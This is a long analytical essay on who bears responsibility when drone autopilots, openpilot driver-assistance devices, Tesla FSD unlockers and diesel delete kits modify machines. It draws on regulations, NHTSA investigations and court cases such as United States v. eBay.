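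ArduPilot's code of conduct applies to the people who develop the program, whom the project can ban for breaking it, but not to someone who only downloads the program. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a member of the development team acknowledged that fighters had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The member wrote that the team could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise such uses. Other participants disagreed about whether the team should want to do more. One was uneasy that ArduPilot supports dropping bags of flour, because the same calculation works for bombs. Another defended the use of armed drones to protect civilians.

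This refusal probably has some effect on a small group that needs help with its code, but it has much less effect on a government with its own engineers. ArduPilot also can't recall the software, just as an AI developer can't recall released model weights.

The organisations around PX4 have taken the opposite approach. Lorenz Meier, who created PX4, runs Auterion, a company that began with open-source drone software and has moved towards defence, according to DRONELIFE. In July 2025 Auterion (2025) announced a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits that "transform manually-operated drones into autonomous weapons systems". The kits fit the definition of added autonomy, and the company adding it has a government customer and a published address.

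A year later, the Dronecode Foundation, which hosts PX4, ran an event to test a military version of MAVLink, the language that many drones and ground stations use to exchange messages. Engineers from 14 companies took part, according to the foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026). The foundation's executive director, Ramón Roche, looked forward to payloads from different suppliers working together by default. The foundation can hardly claim that military modification surprised it, and would presumably say that it has no objection.

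### Duties after somebody alters a drone

An ordinary small drone in the United States doesn't need an airworthiness certificate, but the pilot has to check that it is safe to fly. The FAA is stricter about flights over people. Under its 2019 proposal, described in papers posted on omb.report, a label on the drone would show which kinds of flight over people it qualified for, and the pilot would have to check the label before flying. Anyone who altered the drone so that it no longer qualified would have to remove or cover the old label.

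This division is sensible because the modifier knows what has changed and the pilot can read a label. But the pilot has to rely on the modifier's honesty, because a drone with new software looks the same as before. The FAA may never contact a modifier who leaves the label on.

EU law first makes the manufacturer responsible for a drone's compliance. Drones for the "open" category, meaning lower-risk flights that need no prior permission, carry a class label from C0 to C4. The manufacturer declares that the drone conforms to the rules and puts a CE marking on it, and national authorities can check products on the market, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Importers must confirm that the manufacturer has done the assessment and paperwork, under the chapter *UAS intended to be operated in the 'open' category*. Labels became compulsory for new drones in this category in January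 2024, except for drones that people build themselves, according to Patras Drone Academy's *The use of Drones without marking is extended*.

Article 10 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) covers cases in which importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's duties. EU product laws usually impose those duties on a trader that sells a product under its own name or alters it in a way that could affect compliance. A shop that installed new flight software on a hundred labelled drones and resold them might therefore be treated as their manufacturer.

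An owner who installs the same software at home is neither an importer nor a distributor. The drone's class label depends on a declaration about the drone as the manufacturer built it. If the new software lets the drone exceed a speed limit for its class, the label is probably no longer a sound basis for flying in the open category, even though it remains on the drone. The proposed American rule would at least have required someone to remove the label.

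For riskier flights in the EU's "specific" category, the operator needs an authorisation and must show that the drone meets the authorisation's technical conditions, according to EASA's *FAQ n.135906*. For the less risky of these flights, the authority may accept a class label as evidence. An operator with a modified drone would have to show that it still complies, whoever modified it. This authorisation is the closest the drone rules come to the STC, but it covers one operator's flights and doesn't make the autopilot's author answerable for every copy.

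### Is prior approval worth its price?

The best argument for the STC is that it settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. After a crash, investigators can find the company that designed the autopilot, the requirements it had to meet and the evidence it gave the FAA. The company can't easily claim it never considered the aeroplane, because it had to show how its autopilot would affect that design. Approval also has commercial value. According to AIN (2026), Reliable held commitments for more than 200 installations in April 2026, two years before its target date.

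Lirio Liu, a former head of aircraft certification at the FAA, said in Reliable's April announcement that advances in autonomous technology depend on certification. Drones are a counterexample, because the autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 spread around the world without anything like a supplemental type certificate and have benefited civilians as well as armies.

The main argument against approval is that it keeps some safety devices off the market. Much of the cost of certification is the same however many autopilots a firm sells, and a device that fits only one old model of aeroplane may have few buyers. If the firm with the wing-levelling button gives up, pilots who lose their bearings in cloud will go without it. Reliable's experience shows that certification can be slow even when the applicant is well funded and needs no exemptions, but not how many safety devices the process has kept out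 of light aircraft. That number is hard to find because accident reports don't list products that a firm decided not to develop. Still, the FAA's no-hazard STC and its pilot programme suggest that the agency considers the full process too heavy for some purposes.

Operation Spiderweb is weaker evidence against lighter regulation of drones than it first appears. A wartime security service wouldn't ask a civil aviation regulator to approve its autopilot, and it could have kept using an old copy of ArduPilot even if the project had shut down. An approval requirement would mainly have affected companies and hobbyists who obey the law.

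The difference in treatment is easier to defend given the harm each machine could do. A loaded Caravan weighs about four tonnes and shares airports with passenger aircraft, while a crash of a small drone over an empty field would mostly damage only the drone. The drone rules already reflect this difference by requiring more evidence before riskier flights. Prior approval also depends on regulators having a way to enforce it. An aeroplane has a registration, a maintenance record and usually a mechanic who could lose a licence for fitting an unapproved part, while the owner of a home-built drone may be the only person regulators can act against.

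## A driver-assistance kit for ordinary cars: openpilot from 2016 to 2026

Comma.ai sells a driver-assistance device for cars made by other companies. It doesn't need prior approval to do so, whereas a company selling an autopilot for another manufacturer's aeroplane must satisfy the FAA first. The current device, the comma four, costs $999, with no subscription for the driver assistance, according to 汽车商业评论. NHTSA first questioned the idea in 2016, before comma had delivered a product, and is now investigating after three deaths.

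### How the device drives the car

The comma four has cameras and a computer but no motors, so openpilot has to steer and change speed through the car's own machinery.

It does so through the CAN bus (controller area network), the shared wiring that a car's computers use to exchange short messages. One computer might broadcast wheel speed and another the angle of the steering wheel. A basic CAN message is labeled by type but carries no proof of who sent it, so the steering computer will generally act on a correctly formed request, whatever device sent it. Comma's cable plugs in where the factory camera was connected, which is a convenient place to send such requests from.

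Suppose a car is drifting towards the right-hand edge of its lane. Openpilot repeats roughly these steps many times a second:

1. A trained model analyses the camera images and estimates where the lane goes and where the other vehicles are.
2. The software reads the car's speed, steering angle and cruise-control status from the CAN bus.
3. Planning code works out how far to steer left and, on cars where openpilot also controls speed, whether to accelerate or brake.
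4. Safety code compares the resulting command with fixed limits and blocks it if it is too strong or too sudden.
5. The device sends the command over the CAN bus, and the car's own power steering turns the wheels.

Some of openpilot's limits make stopped cars harder to handle. IT之家 reports that Comma acknowledges on its website that openpilot's cruise control may perform worse when a vehicle in the lane isn't moving, and that the design restricts how hard openpilot can brake. The restriction is sensible because camera systems sometimes detect obstacles that aren't there, and a car that brakes violently for a shadow may be hit from behind.

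But gentle braking lengthens a car's stopping distance, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 80 mph (about 36 metres per second), a car limited to a deceleration of, say, 3.5 metres per second squared needs over 180 metres to stop, compared with about 80 metres for an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. With the 3.5 limit, openpilot would have to recognise a stationary car from more than 180 metres away or rely on the driver to brake harder.

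Comma tells drivers that they must always be able to take over immediately by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. They can take their hands off the wheel but have to keep their eyes on the road, and a camera watches them for distraction and fatigue. 汽车商业评论 points out that the camera may encourage some drivers to relax, because they expect a warning if their attention slips.

Drivers can use openpilot on any road and set it to speeds up to 90 mph, although it doesn't recognise traffic lights or stop signs, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026). A driver on a town street therefore has to watch for red lights while the car steers itself.

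### What a fork can change

A fork of openpilot can change the display, add driving functions, use a different version of the driving model or change how the car steers and brakes. It can even alter the safety code in step 4, subject to comma's rules for forks.

Some of these changes, such as a new colour scheme, are harmless. A fork that makes the steering smoother might be safer than the original, or it might react too slowly on a sharp bend. A fork that stops the camera from checking the driver removes the main safeguard against falling asleep at the wheel. 快科技 reports that forks bypass some of the official version's safety restrictions, but this doesn't show that a missing restriction caused any particular crash.

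Some car owners run the software on a phone instead of buying comma's hardware, according to 快科技. Comma's sales records would not identify these people, so a recall of its devices would miss them even if it reached every device the company had sold.

### From the comma one to the comma four

George Hotz, already famous for breaking into the first iPhone, founded comma in 2015. Within months he was showing reporters an Acura that used added cameras and a computer to steer itself on the motorway. In 2016 comma announced a commercial version, the comma one, for $999.

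NHTSA intervened before comma had shipped any devices. In October 2016 it sent the company a special order, a formal demand for information, asking how owners would install the device, how it worked and what safety measures it had. The agency mainly argued that comma had to account for foreseeable misuse. Even if the company told drivers that they remained responsible, some would probably trust the device too much. Similarly, liability for altered machines can depend on whether the alteration was foreseeable.

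The order required comma to answer questions but did not ban the comma one. Hotz cancelled the product anyway and complained publicly about the regulatory process. About a month later, comma released openpilot and its early hardware designs for anyone to use.

This made it much less clear who would be liable after a crash. If comma had sold the comma one as a finished device and it had steered a car into a barrier, an injured person could have sued comma as the manufacturer. Now an owner could download the software, buy the parts and assemble the device at home. Comma could argue that it had only published information and that the owner had made the product. The injured person could reply that comma wrote the code that steered the car and published it for people to drive with. Both arguments are reasonable, and liability might depend on whether the fault was in comma's code or the owner's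 assembly.

It is unclear whether NHTSA's intervention made anyone safer. It kept a finished product off the market for a while, and few people would have had the patience to build their own. But it also preceded the open-source release that made forks possible. 汽车商业评论 traces two of comma's current problems to that release: its devices run many different versions of the software, and investigators struggle to reconstruct what a car was doing before a crash. Hotz had long been interested in opening up closed systems, so he might have published the code anyway.

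Comma later returned to selling complete devices. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, rated the comma two highly in 2020. IT之家 reports that Hotz withdrew from daily management in 2022. Comma has made the comma four in its own San Diego factory since 2025, with a staff of a few dozen. By 2026, NHTSA was again dealing with a company that made devices at a known address and sold them to customers.

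### Why NHTSA can investigate a device that isn't a car

NHTSA has authority over "motor vehicle equipment" as well as vehicles, and it counts driver-assistance systems as equipment. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) explicitly includes Level 2 systems, along with any software that someone installs on a vehicle or uses to control it. The agency therefore has authority over Comma even though Comma has never built a car. Equipment makers, like carmakers, must recall products with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

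The order also makes companies report crashes. For a Level 2 system, a company must file a report within five days of learning about a crash on a public road if both of these conditions hold:

- The system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. A failed attempt to switch it on counts too.
- Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

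Comma is on the list of companies that must report crashes. A company can't wait to verify the facts before reporting, even if it learned of the crash from a customer, a news article or a lawsuit. Late or false reports can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's order defines a manufacturer as any person who develops vehicle equipment, and "person" includes individuals as well as companies. A volunteer who writes a fork of openpilot at home seems to qualify. But the reporting duty starts only when NHTSA serves the order on someone. The agency could presumably serve it on a fork's developer if it knew who that was. The developer would then be responsible for reporting crashes in strangers' cars, probably with much less information than comma has.

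Even comma may know little about a crash. Its devices upload some driving data by default, but owners can switch this off. In its March 2026 report on Ford's factory system, the NTSB criticised manufacturers for not knowing enough about crashes involving partial automation. If a large carmaker has this problem with its own cars, comma, with a few dozen employees, is likely to have it too.

### The 2026 investigation

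NHTSA's September 2026 investigation, preliminary evaluation PE26007, covers openpilot and comma's last three devices: the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. Lambert reports that the agency learned of the crashes from companies' crash reports, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police. In five crashes, cars with comma devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four of them injured eleven others. (Carscoops gives a total of 14 injuries, which includes the deaths.)

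NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in multiple crashes, and thinks openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. A device can be on without being engaged, displaying a picture of the road while the driver does all the steering. For each crash, investigators need to establish whether openpilot was controlling the car, which controls it had, and whether the factory's cruise control was working at the same time.

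In September 2025 a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle on a Missouri motorway at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep, according to a police report and lawsuit papers that Honda cited. If this is right, the main question is why the driver monitoring didn't stop the car from continuing at that speed. The camera may have missed the driver's closed eyes, the driver may have slept through the warnings, or someone may have switched the monitoring off. Comma would be much easier to blame for a weak warning than for a fork that broke Comma's rules by removing the warning.

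The Utah crash, in July 2026, is more directly about detection. A 2021 Toyota Corolla running openpilot hit a stopped saloon near Mona at about 56 mph. A car at that speed can stop in about 90 metres, even with braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared. If openpilot was controlling the speed, investigators will want to know when it first detected the saloon and whether it braked at all.

NHTSA also compared comma's advertising with its instructions. The company promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention, but its fine print requires the driver to be alert and ready to take over at all times. A driver can satisfy both by watching the road for hours without touching the wheel, but people are bad at watching for rare events. After many uneventful drives, a driver may well stop looking for the stationary car that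 openpilot can't handle. NHTSA raised the same objection in 2016 and now has crashes to test it against.

Other driver-assistance systems also struggle with stopped vehicles, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla and Ford over similar crashes. Comma's problem is therefore less unusual, but it is also harder for the company to say that it didn't expect the danger.

Neither comma nor Hotz had responded to requests for comment when TechCrunch reported on the investigation in September. As of early December, none of the agency's ten newest investigations, opened between 23 October and 19 November, was an upgrade of the comma case, according to NHTSA data. The agency has not found that openpilot is defective.

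### Who is responsible for the Louisiana crash?

The Louisiana crash is the best documented of the five. A Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit an empty police car. Two of the RAV4's passengers died, and its driver and front passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries. Louisiana State Police reported that the crash happened just before 8:30 pm in the left lane of Interstate 10, where the marked police car was standing with its emergency lights on. Officers were dealing with an earlier crash at the time, according to WBRZ's *LSP investigating crash that left 2 people from Ohio dead*.

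The device was reportedly running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. Comma filed a crash report, which is weak evidence that the system was engaged, because the company has to report only crashes in which it was. But a company facing large fines might also file a report when it isn't sure.

**Toyota** probably bears the least responsibility, because it sold a car with its own driver-assistance system and somebody else replaced part of it. Under New York's *Robinson* rule, that could defeat a design claim against Toyota, although a Louisiana court would apply its own state's law. A critic could still argue that Toyota knew about devices like comma's and built a car whose steering responds to messages from unknown senders. Carmakers can prevent this by requiring each message to have a cryptographic signature.

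A claim that Toyota failed to warn drivers would also be difficult. Anyone who unplugs a factory camera and attaches another company's computer to the windscreen knows that the result isn't Toyota's product, and comma already tells drivers to stay alert. Toyota's position would be worse if one of its own systems had failed, for example if investigators found that the RAV4's factory emergency braking was still connected and should have reacted to the police car.

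**Comma** bears more responsibility, even though it apparently didn't write the version in the car. It designed the device, chose to let it run other people's software and knew that openpilot had trouble with stationary vehicles. If FrogPilot inherited this weakness unchanged, comma can't easily blame the alteration, because the same crash might have happened with the official version. Comma's warnings would help its defence but might not be enough, just as the warnings on the post-hole digger did not protect its manufacturer.

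Comma's best defence would be that FrogPilot had changed something important, such as the driver monitoring or the braking. Comma's rules forbid forks from weakening the monitoring, and it could compare itself to the manufacturer in *Robinson*, which had objected to the hole in the safety gate. But Comma deliberately makes a device that runs forks, whereas that manufacturer had not designed its gate to be cut. Comma's device is closer to the forklift whose manufacturer made it usable without its overhead guard. Comma could instead design its devices to run only versions that have passed its safety tests. That would annoy many of its keenest customers, and 汽车商业评论 describes this choice between openness and control as the main one facing the company.

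The responsibility of FrogPilot's developers depends almost entirely on what they changed. If they altered the braking and the new code failed to slow the RAV4, they made the part that caused the deaths, and it shouldn't matter much that it was free. If they changed only the display and a few comfort settings, it would be unreasonable to blame them for the crash. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the passengers in the back seat never accepted one. A lawsuit might still achieve little if the developers have no insurance and little money.

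Arguably, publishing a fork also creates a duty to test it. Comma can test each release on its own cars, while a small group of volunteers may rely on users to find the problems. Users can accept that risk for themselves but not for a police officer standing at the roadside. But a volunteer who fixes a bug that comma has ignored may make the roads safer, and a heavy duty to test could discourage such fixes too.

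**The driver** would bear most of the responsibility if he was high on MDMA, as police allege. Any driver-assistance system needs someone fit to take over, and a marked police car with flashing lights is easy to see. Comma's camera may not have helped, since it checks for distraction and fatigue, and a drugged driver can have his eyes open and on the road.

But others may also be responsible when the driver is guilty. The NTSB's report on the crashes involving Ford's system listed both alcohol-impaired driving and the limitations of partial automation among the safety issues. Both could have contributed to the Louisiana crash too. A court would need to decide whether the RAV4 would have hit the police car without the device. The impaired driver might have crashed sooner if openpilot hadn't kept the car in its lane. But he might also have paid more attention if he had been steering, or even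 decided not to drive.

In Missouri, by contrast, comma might bear a larger share of the responsibility if its official software was running and the driver had simply fallen asleep. People fall asleep at the wheel even in cars without driver assistance, and comma fitted a camera partly to detect fatigue.

### Three deaths in 400 million miles

Comma's website claims more than 400 million miles of use. Three deaths over that distance is 0.75 per 100 million miles, while the average on American roads in recent years has been a little over 1. These figures can't establish whether openpilot is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

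First, there are too few deaths to show whether openpilot is safer than average. If deaths were independent random events, the 95% interval for the true average, given three deaths, would be about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by four to get deaths per 100 million miles gives a rate between 0.15 and 2.2, which ranges from much safer than average to about twice as dangerous. The real uncertainty is larger, because two of the three people died in the same car. One more crash with two deaths, like the one in Louisiana, would raise the rate from 0.75 to 1.25, and openpilot would look worse than average.

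The deaths and the miles may also cover different periods. Comma's mileage total is cumulative, while the three crashes with known dates happened between September 2025 and July 2026. If all three deaths fell within a single year, and comma's customers drove 100 million of their 400 million miles in that year, the rate for the year would be 3 deaths per 100 million miles, or four times the headline figure. The date of the other fatal crash isn't public. That crash is probably the one whose report Lambert could not find in the federal data, since only one of the four he found was fatal.

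NHTSA may not know about every death either. It started its investigation with the crashes it had heard about, and a police officer at a crash might not realise that the small device on the windscreen had been steering. But the count could also be too high. If the driver was steering in one of the fatal crashes, openpilot shouldn't be blamed for those deaths, though they belong in the count if the question is whether owning the device is dangerous.

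The national average also may not be a fair comparison for openpilot, because it includes old cars without airbags, motorcycles and dark country roads. Comma's device works only in fairly modern cars, and its owners probably use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. A human driver in the same car on the same motorway might have a rate well below 0.75. Openpilot's record also benefits from its drivers' work, because when an alert driver prevents a crash by braking for a stopped car that the software missed, the miles still count towards that record.

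The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' American lobby group, makes a similar complaint about the federal crash reports. In a comment posted on omb.report, it argued that the data are of limited use because nobody adjusts them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. The lobby has an interest in playing down the reports, but it is right about this. The reports can still reveal a pattern, such as five cars hitting slow or stationary vehicles, which can justify an investigation even without a reliable death rate.

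A fair comparison would use the same car models on the same kinds of road, with and without openpilot engaged, and would separate the official software from each fork. It would also count events more frequent than deaths, such as crashes that inflate an airbag, so that the result didn't depend on one fatal crash in Louisiana. Comma could probably do part of this with the data its devices upload. But the results would omit owners who have switched off uploads, who may include some of the people running the riskiest forks.

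## Devices that remove a lock or a safeguard: Tesla unlockers and diesel kits

Unlike Comma's customers, who let another company's software steer their cars, some Tesla owners in South Korea switched on software that Tesla had installed but locked. The software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, but despite its name it is only a Level 2 system. On 27 October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had referred 80 people to prosecutors for enabling FSD on cars without approval for it. They also seized 21 devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026).

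### The 80 owners

Some owners imported devices from Europe or China, and others built their own. One suspect who works in IT used open-source code from GitHub and technical information about the car's electronics, according to IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026). The devices reportedly plug into the CAN bus and bypass a regional software lock. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* explains that they work because Tesla builds the same computer into every car.

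Unlocking a car is cheap. A Dutch developer has published code for this that runs on a $20 circuit board, according to *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod* (Loynds, 2026). Ready-made devices cost around €500.

Reports disagree about whether police arrested the owners. Kenney (2026), in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, wrote that they did, while Loynds described the suspects as "booked". The Korean wording probably explains the confusion. Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) reported the "geomgeo" and referral of the 80 suspects. Police use "geomgeo" for catching or identifying a suspect, whether or not they take anyone into custody. Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*, drawing partly on the Korea JoongAng Daily, wrote that police referred the cases without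 arrests, which is very likely correct.

The owners face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $13,600. Police warned that FSD enabled this way might misread the road or act against the driver's intentions, but they knew of no crashes caused by the unlocking. They also found that some suspects had discussed online how to stop the car from recording what they had done.

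### Safety lock or legal boundary?

Whether a Tesla in South Korea may use FSD depends on where Tesla built it. Under the country's free trade agreement with the United States, American-made cars that meet US safety standards don't need Korean certification, as DigitalToday reported in March. Cars from Tesla's Shanghai factory do need it, and nobody has certified them for FSD.

In April 2026, 4,292 of the 180,684 Teslas in South Korea could legally use FSD, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. By October about 45,000 could. Money Today's *With FSD unlocked, used Teslas become 'precious'* (2026) describes Tesla extending FSD to older Model 3 and Model Y cars, which probably accounts for much of the increase. The owner of an older Model Y built in the United States can therefore legally use FSD in Seoul, while the owner of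 a newer one built in Shanghai could go to prison for using it.

The lock on the Chinese-made cars mainly reflects a legal distinction rather than a finding that FSD in the American cars is acceptable on Korean roads. *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tesla Korea's country manager, Seo Young-deuk, told the National Assembly in October that the company had never asked the authorities for a test. The American standards that the trade agreement accepts contain little about Level 2 systems.

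The unlocking devices still pose risks. Tesla has presumably never tested its software with a third-party circuit board sending it messages, and an owner who stops the car from keeping records makes a crash harder to investigate. The boundary also has some safety value, because it lets South Korea require a test before most of its Teslas can use FSD. Loynds also describes a more worrying method, in which someone used hardware from a newer Tesla to enable FSD on cars that Tesla never intended to have it.

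A group of Tesla owners in South Korea sued for refunds of an FSD option that had been unusable there for nine years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility*. Tesla replied that regulation was the only obstacle and that it had never promised a date. Kalmowitz (2026) reports a related allegation in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*. Such an owner might feel that the device only delivers what they paid for, but it still puts other road users at risk without their consent.

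### What Tesla did

Tesla Korea found the vulnerability and reported it to the transport ministry as a cybersecurity threat. On 31 March the ministry warned owners that unlocking FSD breaks two articles of the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Article 35 forbids unauthorised changes to software that could affect safe driving. Article 29 forbids driving a car that doesn't meet the safety standards, and in the ministry's view an unlocked Tesla doesn't meet them.

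Tesla also began switching FSD off remotely when it detected an unlocked car. It emailed owners and sent warnings through its app, and violators could lose their warranty, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Cracks Down on FSD "Jailbreaking"* (2026). Attempts fell sharply in April but didn't stop, so the ministry asked police to investigate, as The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request* reported. By 28 April the authorities had recorded 85 attempts.

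The fall in April is the best evidence of deterrence in this case, and it came six months before police announced the 80 referrals. But it's hard to tell how much of the fall was due to Tesla's remote shutdowns and how much to the ministry's threat of prison, because both began at around the same time. Owners may also have become better at avoiding detection. Industry officials told The Investor that Tesla's updates had limited effect, and privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars.

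The 80 suspects were car owners, some of whom had built their own devices. Loynds mentions no action against the Dutch developer, who warns on the project's page that the code could void a warranty and lead Tesla to intervene remotely. Police in Seoul would struggle to prosecute a programmer in the Netherlands or a seller in China, but the owners' cars were registered in Korea.

If an unlocked Tesla injures someone, Tesla will be in a weaker position than Toyota in the Louisiana crash, because Tesla's own software would be driving and the company has known since at least March that outsiders can enable it. Its best defence would be that it locked the feature, reported the flaw and switched the feature off wherever it detected the unlock.

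### A weight on the steering wheel

The Autopilot Buddy was a much simpler device, a weight that clipped onto one side of the steering wheel. Tesla's Autopilot checked whether drivers were holding the wheel by measuring the small turning force of their hands, and it warned them if it detected none. The sensor registered the weight's steady pull as a resting hand, so the warnings stopped.

In June 2018 NHTSA sent the company behind it, Dolder, Falco and Reese Partners, a cease-and-desist letter and gave it ten days to certify that it had ended US marketing and sales. The agency objected that the device disabled an important safeguard and put other road users at risk as well as the customer. That September, Electrek reported that the product was back on sale as a "phone mount".

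Federal law has a general rule against disabling safety equipment, but it fits this case badly. The "make inoperative" rule, which Congress passed in 1974, bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling a part that a carmaker installed to comply with a federal safety standard. It prohibits a garage from disconnecting a working airbag but doesn't stop an owner from doing so at home, although state law may.

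The rule also protects only what the standards require. No federal standard requires a Level 2 car to check that the driver is holding the wheel, so even a garage that fitted an Autopilot Buddy might not have broken the rule. The same problem applies to a fork of openpilot that switches off the driver-monitoring camera, since comma fitted that camera voluntarily. NHTSA's power over unsafe vehicle equipment is more useful here, because it doesn't depend on a standard covering the disabled part. But that power applies to companies that make equipment, so it probably doesn't reach an owner who ties a bag of sand to the wheel.

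Congress may have had good reasons to leave owners out. Federal officials can't inspect every garage, and someone who removes their own seat belt mostly endangers themselves. The same 1974 law ended a requirement for interlocks that stopped a car from starting until the people in front buckled up, which many drivers hated. But this reasoning is less convincing for a driver monitor, because anyone who defeats it also endangers other people on the road. South Korea's Article 35 avoids both gaps by applying to owners and to any software that could affect safe driving.

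Stopping one seller did not end the practice. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, August 2026) describes drivers posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while FSD drove. Tesla can probably improve the check more easily than NHTSA can find everyone who sells a weight. Tesla has since added a cabin camera that watches the driver's face, but drivers then look for ways to fool the camera.

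### Diesel delete kits

American law is much stricter about pollution controls. Modern diesel pickup trucks have a filter that catches soot and a catalyst that breaks down nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. They also recirculate some exhaust gas through the engine so that it produces less of these gases. A delete kit removes some or all of this equipment. The hardware is often just a length of pipe that replaces the filter. Because the engine's computer would detect the missing parts and cut the power, the kit also needs a "delete tune", software that stops the computer from checking for them.

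Owners install diesel kits to get more power, use less fuel or avoid expensive repairs, and the kits expose everyone downwind to more pollution. Ordinary liability law is almost useless against this harm, because people with asthma can't show which truck caused an attack.

The Clean Air Act instead prohibits the tampering itself. Since 1990 the prohibition has covered any person who knowingly removes or disables a vehicle's emission controls, including the vehicle's owner. A separate provision makes it illegal to manufacture, sell, offer or install a part whose principal effect is to defeat those controls, if the person knows or should know that it will be used that way. The maximum civil penalty is about $5,900 for each part sold or for each vehicle an owner alters. Manufacturers and dealers who tamper can pay ten times as much.

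Sellers often label the kits for racing or off-road use only, but so many trucks have been altered that this is hard to believe. In November 2020, enforcement staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, about 15% of those originally sold with them. The altered trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes. The EPA compared the effect on air quality to putting nine million more legal diesel pickups on the road.

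The estimate is probably too low, because it relies on sales evidence from companies the EPA had investigated and leaves out larger commercial trucks. But it comes from an agency that was arguing for more enforcement at the time. Even if the true number were half the estimate, the tampering ban would have failed to stop a very large number of people.

The EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023 and concluded about 170 civil cases, concentrating on businesses. In 2024 one of the larger sellers, Rudy's Performance Parts of North Carolina, and its owner agreed to pay about $10 million in criminal fines and civil penalties. A vehicle owner who knows that the agency mainly pursues businesses has little reason to fear a penalty for tampering.

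The federal government has since become more lenient. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic who had served part of a one-year prison sentence after his business disabled the diagnostic systems on hundreds of trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with those systems. It kept civil enforcement, and the announcement didn't change the Clean Air Act. But the prospect of prison is likely to deter owners more than civil penalties, which a company may treat as a business expense.

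### Is a marketplace a seller?

If small sellers keep reappearing, acting against the website where they advertise might be more effective. The Justice Department tried this in September 2023, when it sued eBay in a federal court in Brooklyn for allegedly selling more than 343,000 devices that defeat emission controls. The lawsuit also covered pesticides and paint strippers. eBay responded that it was already blocking more than 99.9% of listings for these products.

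Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed *United States v. eBay* in September 2024, partly because she concluded that the Clean Air Act's ban on selling defeat devices or offering to sell them did not apply to eBay, since it never owned or possessed the devices. The government had argued that eBay did much more than display advertisements, because it promoted listings and processed payments, but Merchant found that this did not make it the seller.

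Merchant also held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected eBay. This 1996 law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The sellers had written the listings, and eBay's tools worked the same way for defeat devices as for other products. Section 230's exception for federal criminal charges did not apply because the government had brought a civil case.

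The reasoning about ownership may not protect some other marketplaces. A company that stores a seller's kits in its own warehouse and ships them to buyers would have a harder time using eBay's first argument, because it possesses the goods. eBay, however, can profit from the sale of an illegal part without being liable under the Clean Air Act. The best argument for this outcome is that a marketplace with over a billion listings can't examine each one, and might respond to liability by banning legal car parts as well.

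The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Brooklyn, refused to apply Section 230 in a similar case in August 2025. EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port, with an app and an online service that let independent technicians send software to the vehicle. The government alleged that drivers used the system to install delete tunes. EZ Lynk argued that other people had written the tunes, and a trial judge dismissed the case. The Second Circuit revived it because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk worked with the tunes' creators, and a company that helps develop illegal material can't claim that it was only the host.

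EZ Lynk resembles comma more closely than eBay does, because EZ Lynk and comma both make a device on which customers run outsiders' software. Comma's written ban on weakening driver monitoring could therefore be valuable evidence that it wasn't helping anyone remove the safeguard, if comma enforces the ban. GitHub is more like eBay. If it merely hosts the Tesla unlocking code, an American court would probably apply Section 230 to a civil claim about the code. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows that material is illegal and doesn't remove it promptly.

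### Whom does punishment deter?

Punishing users works best when the authorities can find them. Tesla could detect unlocked cars remotely, and South Korean police followed up with 80 cases. A deleted diesel truck doesn't transmit its status to anyone, but an emissions inspection can catch it in states that have one. The size of the penalty may matter less. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told The Investor that an American-built Tesla cost about 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one and that FSD cost another 8 to 9 million. The maximum fine is therefore less than some owners saved by using a device, and they may be deterred more if Tesla keeps switching their cars back to normal.

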